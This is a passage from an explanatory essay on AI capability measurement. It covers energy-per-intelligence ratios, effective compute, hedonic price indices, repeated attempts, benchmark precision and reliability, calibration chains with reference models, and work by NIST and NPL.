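where sᵢ, between 0 and 1, is how well the system does task i, and wᵢ is the weight of that task. A meter can measure the power, but somebody has to choose the tasks and weights. Suppose system U draws 200 watts and solves 80% of programming tasks and 20% of legal ones, while system V draws 100 watts and solves 30% and 40%. With equal weights, U uses 400 watts per unit of intelligence and V uses 286. If programming counts for 90% of the total, U uses 270 and V uses 323, so U becomes the more efficient system.

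Perrier also derives a lower limit on this ratio from Landauer's principle. The derivation assumes that a system's intelligence is at most some constant times the number of operations that destroy information. Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear how generally this assumption holds.

*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) defines intelligence as the goal-directed work a system causes in its surroundings, divided by the information it irreversibly processes. The unit is joules per nat. Fagan calculates the work by comparing what happened with what would have happened if the system had been passive, so work that would have occurred anyway doesn't count.

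Work and irreversibility are physical quantities, but doing a lot of work need not take much intelligence. A program that opens a dam's gates with one command releases an enormous amount of energy, while a program that proves a theorem changes almost nothing outside the computer. Fagan therefore counts only the work that serves a goal, which someone outside the system has to specify. The result also depends on where the system ends and which of its internal states count as different. Fagan would choose both to maximise the system's efficiency, but that efficiency already depends on the goal.

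In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) propose two measures in bits per joule, which they call "benchmark-relative rather than universal". The first, a version of epiplexity, is how much structure a system learns about its environment per joule. The second is empowerment per joule, where empowerment is how much information a system's actions can carry to its later observations. A robot that can reliably reach any of eight rooms has three bits of empowerment. Empowerment measures what the body makes possible, so two robots with the same body have the same empowerment even if only one of them can find its way around.

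Even a figure in joules depends on which energy flows we count. A reversible circuit can copy data into blank memory while releasing as little heat as we like, if it runs slowly enough. If we ignore the energy used to blank the memory, the system can learn any number of bits per joule. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore ask researchers to report which energy flows they counted, including cooling, sensors and idle time.

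Their worked example compares two language models from the Pythia family, one with 410 million parameters and one with a billion. On a standard test, the larger model needs about 0.45 fewer bits per token, and they estimate that its training took 4.4 billion more joules. Over a billion tokens of text, that is 450 million fewer bits, or about 0.1 bits saved per extra joule. If they had chosen ten billion tokens, the same models and training energy would have given 1 bit per joule.

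Measures like these can help engineers choose between systems that do the same job. They are less suitable as measures of capability, for the reason Legg and Hutter gave with their rat example. If one system got a tenth of another's task score but used a hundredth of the power, its rating on Perrier's ratio would be ten times higher.

### Training compute as a yardstick

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. It measures an input to training, and two models with the same count can differ greatly in what they can do. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) also separates this count from the time, power and hardware needed to perform the operations, all of which fall as engineering improves.

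*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses compute in a way that does reflect behaviour. Suppose a developer trains a model with compute C and then improves it, for example by teaching it to use a web browser. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, where C′ is the training compute the developer would have needed to reach the same score without the improvement. If a model trained with 10²⁴ operations has a gain of 5, its effective compute is 5 × 10²⁴ operations.

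Effective compute works like an octane rating, with a series of reference models in place of the reference fuels, and the result again depends on the test. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from InstructGPT, a method that trains a model on examples and ratings of good replies. The gain was equivalent to multiplying training compute by more than 3,900 on following instructions and by more than 130 on some other language tests, but many tests showed no gain. One model can therefore have very different amounts of effective compute on different tests.

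Compute ratios have a stable meaning in some narrow settings. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), a program needed about twice its opponent's compute to win two-thirds of its games. This held while the programs played well above random but short of perfectly. Once a program plays perfectly, extra compute can't improve its results.

### Gains that grow with scale

Even on a single test, an improvement can be worth more compute to a large developer than to a small one. Suppose an old training method and a new one have these losses above the floor, the loss that even a perfect model would have:

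- old method: C^(−0.10)
- new method: 0.896 × C^(−0.12)

Here C is training compute, measured in multiples of a small training run. The new method's loss starts slightly lower and falls faster as compute grows.

| Training compute | Excess loss, old method | Excess loss, new method | Compute the old method needs to match the new | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 3 | 3 |
| 400 | 0.55 | 0.44 | about 4,000 | about 10 |

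The new method is worth 3 times the compute in the small run and 10 times in the large one. Because the gain varies with scale, switching the reference from one method to the other changes the ratios between models as well as the unit. Of the two models trained with the new method, the larger has 400 times the effective compute of the smaller if we use the new method as the reference, but about 1,300 times if we use the old one. If the two methods' curves had the same slope, the gain would be the same at every scale, and the switch would change only the unit.

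*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with the older LSTM networks they replaced. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an excess loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach the lower loss of 2.5. Extending the curves to the training budgets of 2023, the paper estimated that switching from LSTMs to an early transformer recipe was equivalent to multiplying compute by 352. The largest transformer tested had only 29 million parameters, so a small error in the slope of either curve could change that estimate a great deal.

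Most of the other changes they tested seem to give a nearly constant gain. A modern transformer and one without four later improvements had almost the same slope. A single number can describe such an improvement, but we can't multiply several of these numbers to get the combined gain. In one set of experiments, the separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but all the changes together gave a gain of 7.9.

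*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) calculates another gain that grows with scale. Researchers at DeepMind found a better way to divide compute between a larger model and more training text. This was equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.75 for a model the size of GPT-2 and by 4 for the much larger PaLM.

The choice of reference can determine whether compute-equivalent gain shows any progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token) trained with more compute each year. The models' compute-equivalent gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays constant at about 2 when measured against ordinary transformers.

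Ho and colleagues estimated with two families of Llama models that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of four or five a year. They assumed that this rate is the same at every scale because they had too little data to test this assumption. Researchers who can run their own experiments can avoid it by reporting a separate gain for each model size, as *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) does for training algorithms. Effective compute is useful for planning when it is reported with a named reference, test and scale, but it does not give a single amount of capability that we could compare across tests.

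### Pricing a product that keeps improving

Companies usually sell access to models at a price per million tokens. To tell whether AI is getting cheaper, economists have to separate changes in price from changes in what the buyer gets. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models with a capability scale fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores. The scale uses a formula similar to that of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

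A matched-model index follows the price of each model from month to month. Zhu's matched-model index fell by only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, because companies seldom cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price. A hedonic index estimates what a model of fixed capability would cost in each month, so it also reflects these improvements. Zhu's hedonic index fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

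The hedonic calculation works like this:

change in log price at fixed capability = change in average log price − β × change in average capability

Here β is how much the log price rises with each unit of capability. In Zhu's data, the average log price rose by 0.07 a year and the capability term was 0.58. Subtracting gives −0.51, a fall of about 40%. The whole decline therefore comes from the capability term, whose size depends on how far apart the scale places the models.

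Zhu tested this dependence by removing six benchmarks that may have been contaminated. The models' ranking hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new orders. But when Zhu treated the capability estimates as exact, removing the benchmarks reduced the estimated annual fall in price from 59% to 32%. With the main method, which allows for error in those estimates, the change was smaller and could have been due to chance. A price index of this kind can't supply a unit of capability, because someone has to choose the intervals of the capability scale before calculating the index.

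There is also no single correct way to average price changes, which economists call the index-number problem. If the price of AI translation halves and the price of AI programming stays the same, prices fall by 50% for a translator and not at all for a programmer. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, Zhu's quality-adjusted index fell by 86% a year when every model counted equally and by 95% when heavily used models counted more.

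A lower price per token does not always make a task cheaper, because the model may use more tokens to finish it. Zhu's data were insufficient to establish whether the quality-adjusted price of a completed task had fallen. Other researchers track the lowest cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) reports that this cost falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year.

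### Willingness to pay

Willingness to pay, the most someone would spend on a system's help, may still be the least bad single summary of its capability. Any overall score needs weights for different tasks, and buyers choose weights that match their own work and lose money if they choose badly. They also consider speed and reliability, which many benchmarks leave out. A company can even compare people with machines by asking how much it would pay a lawyer or an AI system to review the same contract. If it would pay $3,000 a month for one system and $1,000 for another, the first is worth three times as much to that company.

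That ratio describes value to one buyer, which depends on much more than capability. If a rival releases an equally good system for free, the company will no longer pay $1,000 for the cheaper one, although the system itself hasn't changed. Willingness to pay therefore depends on the population of available systems, and also on how much money the buyer has. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any accountant, but it is cheap because calculators are abundant.

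Earnings can also exaggerate differences in ability. Lewis's *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives the example of the greatest footballers, who earn far more than ordinary professionals but don't run ten times faster or kick ten times harder. A small advantage may be enough to win most of the prizes, or small advantages in several skills may combine into a very large one. We can't tell from earnings alone which explanation is right.

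Prices are a poor measure of willingness to pay. Many people use AI for free, and most paying customers would pay more if they had to. Posted prices also leave out volume discounts and enterprise contracts, and they respond slowly to competition. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found that the posted prices of closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, changed in only 4.8% of the months it observed. Economists can get closer to willingness to pay by asking people how much compensation they would want for giving up AI tools for a month.

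Some capabilities have no ordinary market. A regulator who wants to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon can't look up a market price for that help.

### When copies do not add up

Running two copies of a model takes twice the energy, compute and money, but the pair may not be able to do anything that one copy couldn't. Tadepalli criticises economic models of AI research that ignore this and assume that enough weak researchers can substitute for any strong one. Such models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

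Tadepalli's model separates improvements in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from improvements in efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. This is the compute the company uses to run its models, so Tadepalli's "effective compute" means the amount of AI labour available and does not involve matching training runs.

The model treats research tasks as complements, which means that doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. Unlimited copies of an AI can then raise research output to at most

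L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where L is what human researchers would produce alone, α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ describes how easily one task can replace another. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for σ, an AI that can do half the tasks can raise output about sixfold, however many copies the company runs. An AI that can do 90% of the tasks can raise it about 370-fold.

These figures depend heavily on σ. Tadepalli considers values from 0 to 0.83. With half the tasks automated, the limit rises from 2 times human output at σ = 0 to about 59 times at σ = 0.83.

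Greater capability can't replace efficiency either. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough compute to do the work of another 1,000. In Tadepalli's model, research output can at most double, even if AI learns to do almost all tasks, because the same compute has to be divided among them.

Within a single task, however, Tadepalli treats quality and cost as interchangeable. An AI that does a task extremely well counts the same as one that does it adequately at a low enough cost. Tadepalli finds this more acceptable for one task than for research as a whole, but both this and the limits on substitution between tasks are assumptions of the model. Letting an AI attempt the same problem many times tests the trade-off between quality and cost more directly.

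### Repeated attempts

There is an exact composition rule for repeated attempts under two conditions: each attempt has the same independent chance p of success, and someone can recognise a right answer. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model with a 1% chance of solving the problem per attempt has a 63% chance of solving it within 100 attempts and a 99% chance within 500. Under these conditions, many cheap attempts can match the success rate of a much stronger model.

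The average success rate is not enough to predict this benefit. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of solving each problem, while another always solves the same one problem in 100 and never solves the rest. Both score 1% with a single attempt. With 100 attempts at each problem, the first model scores about 63%, but the second still scores 1%. METR's repeated runs suggest that real models are somewhere in between, since runs on the same task gave the same result far more often than they would have if each run had succeeded or failed independently.

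Someone also has to find the right answer among the attempts. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other answers the rest of the time. With a perfect checker, ten attempts raise the chance of success from 30% to 97%. If we instead take the most common answer, failure becomes almost certain as the number of attempts grows.

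Davidson and colleagues estimated how much extra training compute would match the gain from repeated attempts in one favourable case. A model produced 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a second program chose the one it rated highest. This improved the score as much as multiplying the training compute by more than 26, although each answer took about 200 times as much compute to produce. On a programming test, better ways of choosing among thousands of computer programs improved the score as much as multiplying the training compute by about 6. Both estimates use older models and other researchers' published results. They show that running a model more can sometimes replace training a larger one, but not how much more running other kinds of work would need.

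Reporting how a system's score changes with spending avoids assuming a fixed exchange rate. A July note from METR (2026) describes ability this way, with curves for both AI agents and people. Comparing the curves requires a common unit, such as dollars. The note's author expects the AI curves to flatten sooner than the human ones on most present-day tasks. An AI might then do better than a person when each has $10 to spend, but worse when each has $10,000.

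## How could AI tests be calibrated against a common reference?

Even without a universal unit of capability, testers can find the smallest difference their tests can detect and tie their results to references that other laboratories share. Engineers do both for hardness and octane numbers. Finding the smallest detectable difference is mostly a statistical problem, while a shared reference requires questions and models that stay the same for years.

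### A test set as an instrument

A metre stick can't show which of two sheets of paper is thicker, because its marks are too far apart. Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019), in *Metrology for AI*, argue that AI researchers often compare systems without checking whether their test can detect small differences between them. A test set usually becomes a standard because it was the first or the largest of its kind, and researchers seldom question its quality after that. Welty and colleagues propose treating the test set as a measuring instrument and reporting its precision (how closely repeated measurements agree) and its resolution (the smallest difference it can detect).

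Their example is WS353, a set of 353 word pairs such as "computer" and "keyboard". At least 13 people rated the similarity of each pair from 0 to 10. An AI system rates the same pairs, and its score is the correlation between its ranking of the pairs and the ranking by average human rating.

The raters often disagreed. The standard deviation of the ratings for a pair averaged 1.7 points, and the ratings for "precedent" and "antecedent" ranged from 0 to 9.5. When Welty and colleagues repeated the exercise with 50 new raters, the average standard deviation rose to 2.06. The rating for "Arafat" and "peace" fell from 6.73 to 1.19, probably because the news had changed since the original study.

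To find the resolution, they showed people two word pairs at a time and asked which pair was more similar, or whether they were equally similar. The answers agreed with the original ratings 95% of the time when the ratings differed by at least 1.8 points. The ratings differ by less than that in 46% of possible comparisons between word pairs, so much of the human ranking that AI systems are supposed to match is uncertain.

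Welty and colleagues then re-examined four systems with published scores of 0.74, 0.78, 0.81 and 0.84. They compared each system with one human rater at a time, and the results varied so much between raters that no difference between systems was statistically significant. They concluded that WS353 cannot distinguish between the four systems.

That conclusion may be too strong. Their published figures match a calculation that treats two systems' results as unrelated samples, although both systems were scored against the same raters. When Welty and colleagues collected the human ratings twice more, the four systems ranked in the same order each time, but the best system's score fell from 0.84 to 0.75 and then to 0.67, below the worst system's original score. WS353 may rank these systems correctly, but scores based on different sets of human ratings can't be compared.

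### How small a gap can a test detect?

Suppose a model answers about half of 200 independent questions correctly. The standard error of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. If a second model answers a different set of 200 questions, the standard error of the gap between them is √2 times as large, or 5 points. A gap of 3 points then tells us very little about which model is better.

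Giving both models the same questions can help a great deal. A question that both get right, or both get wrong, does not favour either model, so only the questions on which they differ matter. Suppose model A answers 103 of the 200 questions correctly and model B answers 97, a gap of 3 points:

| Questions on which they differ | Only A is right | Only B is right | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
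| 100 | 53 | 47 | 5.0 points |
| 20 | 13 | 7 | 2.2 points |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 1.2 points |

In the first row, the two models' answers are unrelated, so giving them the same questions has no benefit. In the last row, the same 3-point gap is two and a half times its standard error. If the models were equally good, all six differences would favour the same model only about 3% of the time.

Giving models the same questions also reduces the number of questions a tester needs. For a 3-point gap to be twice its standard error, two models with unrelated results would each have to answer about 2,200 questions, while two models that differ on one question in ten would need about 440. But questions that share a passage or a template are not independent, so 200 of them may provide no more information than a much smaller test.

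The right standard error also depends on what the score is supposed to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), shows how to divide the variation in results among its sources. Costa notes that the report also distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population they represent. The standard error needs to include the chance variation from choosing those 200 questions only if the score is used to predict the model's success on similar ones.

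More questions do not help much if the main problem lies in the marking. Truong and Koyejo define reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between models. For a test with n questions and k judges, they calculate it as

reliability = V / (V + Q/n + J/k + E/(nk))

V is the variation between models. Q reflects how far particular questions suit particular models, J reflects how far particular judges favour particular models, and E covers everything else. One of their simulations sets V, Q, J and E to 1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. With 20 questions and one judge, the reliability is 0.75. Using 200 questions with one judge raises it only to 0.77, while using 20 questions with three judges raises it to 0.89.

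A test can be very reliable and still measure the wrong thing. Truong and Koyejo compare such a test to a bathroom scale that reads 70 kg no matter who stands on it. In their example, a programming benchmark takes its questions from a popular tutorial site, and its scores could be highly consistent because some models have memorised the site.

Truong and Koyejo therefore treat validity as a property of a claim rather than of a test. The same scores might support the claim that model A answers more of these questions than model B, but not that A reasons better. They list five kinds of evidence for a claim:

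- The questions cover the ability in question.
- The scores agree with a trusted outside measure.
- The scores relate to those of other tests as theory predicts.
- The results hold outside the test.
- Using the scores has acceptable consequences.

Repeating the test can improve its reliability but cannot supply this evidence.

### The links in a calibration chain

The traceability of a factory thermometer comes from a documented chain of comparisons. A similar system for AI tests would need five parts:

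| Part | Purpose | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference questions | Give every laboratory the same task | Answers leak into training data, or models reach the maximum score |
| Reference models | Reveal changes in the test or its setup | Developers withdraw or update them |
| Links between old and new tests | Allow comparison across versions | Too few models take both tests, or the new test measures something else |
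| A recorded setup | Lets others repeat the test | The harness, prompt or marking method changes |
| An uncertainty budget | Combines the known sources of error | Testers leave out a source or count errors as independent when they are not |

A laboratory can check reference models and reference questions against each other. Suppose it stores a copy of a model that scored 60% on the reference questions in January. If the copy scores 50% in June, and the drop is too large to be chance, something in the setup must have changed, because the model has not. The laboratory should find the cause before it tests anything else.

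The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) has built the same kind of check into a thermometer. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson and colleagues, 2024) describes a thermocouple that contains a small piece of metal with a known melting point. High temperatures gradually distort the thermocouple's readings. When the metal melts, the user can see how far the reading has drifted from the known melting point and correct for the error.

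A stored model can also help detect leaked questions. Suppose it scores 60% on both the old reference questions and a fresh set, which suggests the two sets are about equally difficult. If a new model scores 80% on the old set and 62% on the fresh one, the old questions may have been in its training data. The evidence is stronger with several reference models, since a single model might happen to score the same on two sets that differ in difficulty for other models.

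Keeping the questions secret makes leaks less likely, but testing a model that runs on its developer's servers still means sending the questions there. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the questions for mistakes. Truong and Koyejo report a way to find mistakes from the results, by flagging questions that models with higher scores on the rest of the test are no more likely to get right. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the 50 most suspicious questions had faults, such as a wrong answer key.

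Reference models are hard to maintain when only their developers can run them, because a developer may retire a model or change it without telling anyone. Costa therefore recommends repeatedly testing a panel of "sentinel" models with downloadable weights. This would fill a large gap, since none of the 35 downloadable models in Costa's sample had a METR time horizon. The panel would need new members from time to time, because a model that fails every question on a harder test can't be used to link that test to the old one.

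Testers can link an old test to a new one by running the same models on both. Costa's comparison of seven models on METR's old and new task suites suggested that the new suite spread the models further apart. But seven models are only enough to reliably detect a difference in spacing of about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% difference would take roughly 23 to 31 shared models if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same. Choosing models from across the range of scores could reduce that number.

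A link also depends on how testers express the scores. Costa compared six models on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The gaps between models were about 1.3 times as large on MMLU-Pro when measured in percentage points, but about the same size on both tests when measured in log-odds. Costa treats this comparison as a stress test, because MMLU-Pro also requires more reasoning and offers different answer choices.

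The setup does not always have to be identical. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends always marking models by the same criteria, but allows different prompts when the aim is to measure each model's best performance. A model's score on a prompt that works badly for it is little evidence of its limits. But a score obtained with a tailored prompt should not be added to a series of scores obtained with a standard one. Welty and colleagues would regard a test with a changed procedure as a new instrument.

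The uncertainty budget brings these errors together. Here is an invented one for a model's score on a 200-question test, expressed on the scale of last year's test:

| Source of uncertainty | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Limited number of questions | 3.5 points |
| Wording of the prompt | 2.0 points |
| Marking | 1.5 points |
| Link to last year's test | 2.5 points |
| Combined | 5.0 points |

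If the errors are independent, they combine as they do in a thermometer's calibration chain. Using 800 questions would halve the first entry but reduce the total only to 4 points.

Some of these errors cancel in a comparison. If two models take this year's test, an error in the link to last year's test shifts both scores by about the same amount and hardly affects the gap between them. The same error does matter when this year's best model is compared with last year's. A leak pushes scores in one direction, so testers have to remove the affected questions or estimate a correction.

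### One ruler or a portfolio?

A calibration chain makes results from one family of tests comparable. Perrier proposes a broader programme that would combine three bodies of theory: the representational theory of measurement, the mathematics of probability, and the practical methods of metrology and psychometrics. It divides an AI system into five layers:

1. the physical hardware, where engineers can already measure power in watts;
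2. the operating software, with quantities such as delay and throughput;
3. the model itself, including its weights;
4. its behaviour on tasks;
5. its behaviour in a wider setting, such as cooperation with other AI systems.

Calibrating the hardware layer against SI units is straightforward, but researchers have to infer a system's alignment with human values from many indirect signs. Perrier suggests that anyone making a measurement claim should declare which objects they are comparing, which numbers they are using, how they assign them, and which rescalings would preserve the meaning. The publisher of a leaderboard that only ranks models would then have to acknowledge that the size of the gap between first and second place is meaningless.

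The declaration is already useful, but the larger programme is only an outline. Perrier assumes that AI systems have stable underlying attributes and would treat successful measurement as evidence that they do. The proposal also does not specify how measurements from different layers should fit together.

Costa audited public evidence up to August 2026 on 62 AI systems and found that only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. METR's programme supplied 52 of the 71 main quantitative results. Those 52 results are not independent confirmations, because a common fault in METR's tasks or marking could affect them all.

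Costa recommends a portfolio of measures instead of a single replacement score. It would include the resources a system uses, its performance at different spending levels, its reliability on longer tasks, its safety, and its effects in real workplaces. If a new model scored higher on difficult problems but failed more often on routine ones, a portfolio would show both changes, while an average could hide them.

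The details of the portfolio depend partly on an incomplete sample of AI systems and on Costa's own judgement in rating the 16 types of measurement. The portfolio also leaves the weighting to users when they decide which system to buy or regulate. This seems better than hiding the weights in an average, because each user can choose their own.

### What official bodies have published

In November 2024, governments set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which now includes institutes from nine countries and the European Union. Its members met in San Diego in December 2025 (NIST, 2026) and afterwards renamed the network. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement.

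The network completed its first best-practice document in 2026. It recommends that testers define what they want to measure before choosing a benchmark, check whether the best models already score near the maximum, and consider whether the questions may have leaked. If a computer marks the answers, testers should compare its marks with human judgements on a representative sample.

These are sensible requirements, but the document does not cover how to build tests or interpret results. It also leaves detailed guidance on AI agents, which use tools and act over many steps, to other publications. That is a large omission because agents' scores can change greatly with the harness. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the network will pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

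NIST has worked on both procedure and statistics. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the institute's draft guide to choosing and running automated benchmarks, and to analysing and reporting the results. Keller and colleagues' report covers the statistical models. In a 2025 report on a pilot programme for assessing AI risks, NIST said that work on carrying measurement uncertainty through to the final result was still under development.

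NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also used several of these methods. Its May 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro combined results on a latent capability scale, according to Costa. It also controlled the harness and the number of tokens, used tasks that had not been public, and reported costs. The evaluation was close to a small portfolio with a recorded setup.

In Britain, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) leads a new Centre for AI Measurement. In *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, NPL promises more repeatable and comparable ways to assess AI performance and behaviour. Find a Tender (2026), the UK government's procurement site, lists a four-year contract worth £10.5 million before tax, starting in April 2026. The research that Adel and colleagues reviewed in 2024 was mostly about machine learning as a part of measuring instruments. Measuring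 the capability of general AI systems is a different problem, although the same rules about uncertainty apply.

### Could a standard come too early?

A shared reference could keep attention on a poorly chosen quantity. This can easily happen, as more than 1,500 papers cited WS353, a test whose human ratings often could not distinguish one word pair from another. Once companies, regulators and researchers have years of results on one scale, it becomes hard to replace. Developers may also train their models to score well on an official test without improving the ability it was meant to measure.

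The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automatic marking pushes testers towards abilities that a machine can easily score. For example, an official programming test might count how many programs run correctly but ignore whether another engineer could maintain them. Better calibration would make that count more repeatable, but it would not make it a better measure of software engineering.

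Defenders of early standards can cite octane numbers, which people can use without a complete theory of engine knock because each number refers to a stated procedure. Perrier similarly argues that researchers can make progress on vague concepts by focusing on whether they have a repeatable procedure for measuring them.

This reply works for a result labelled "accuracy on test X, version 2, with harness Y". A legal threshold for dangerous AI would also need evidence about what happens outside the test.

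The objection is therefore strongest against a single official capability score and much weaker against common rules for storing reference models, recording setups, linking test versions and reporting uncertainty. Testers will need these rules whatever quantity they eventually choose to measure. Storing models is urgent, because nobody can run a deleted model on a better test later.
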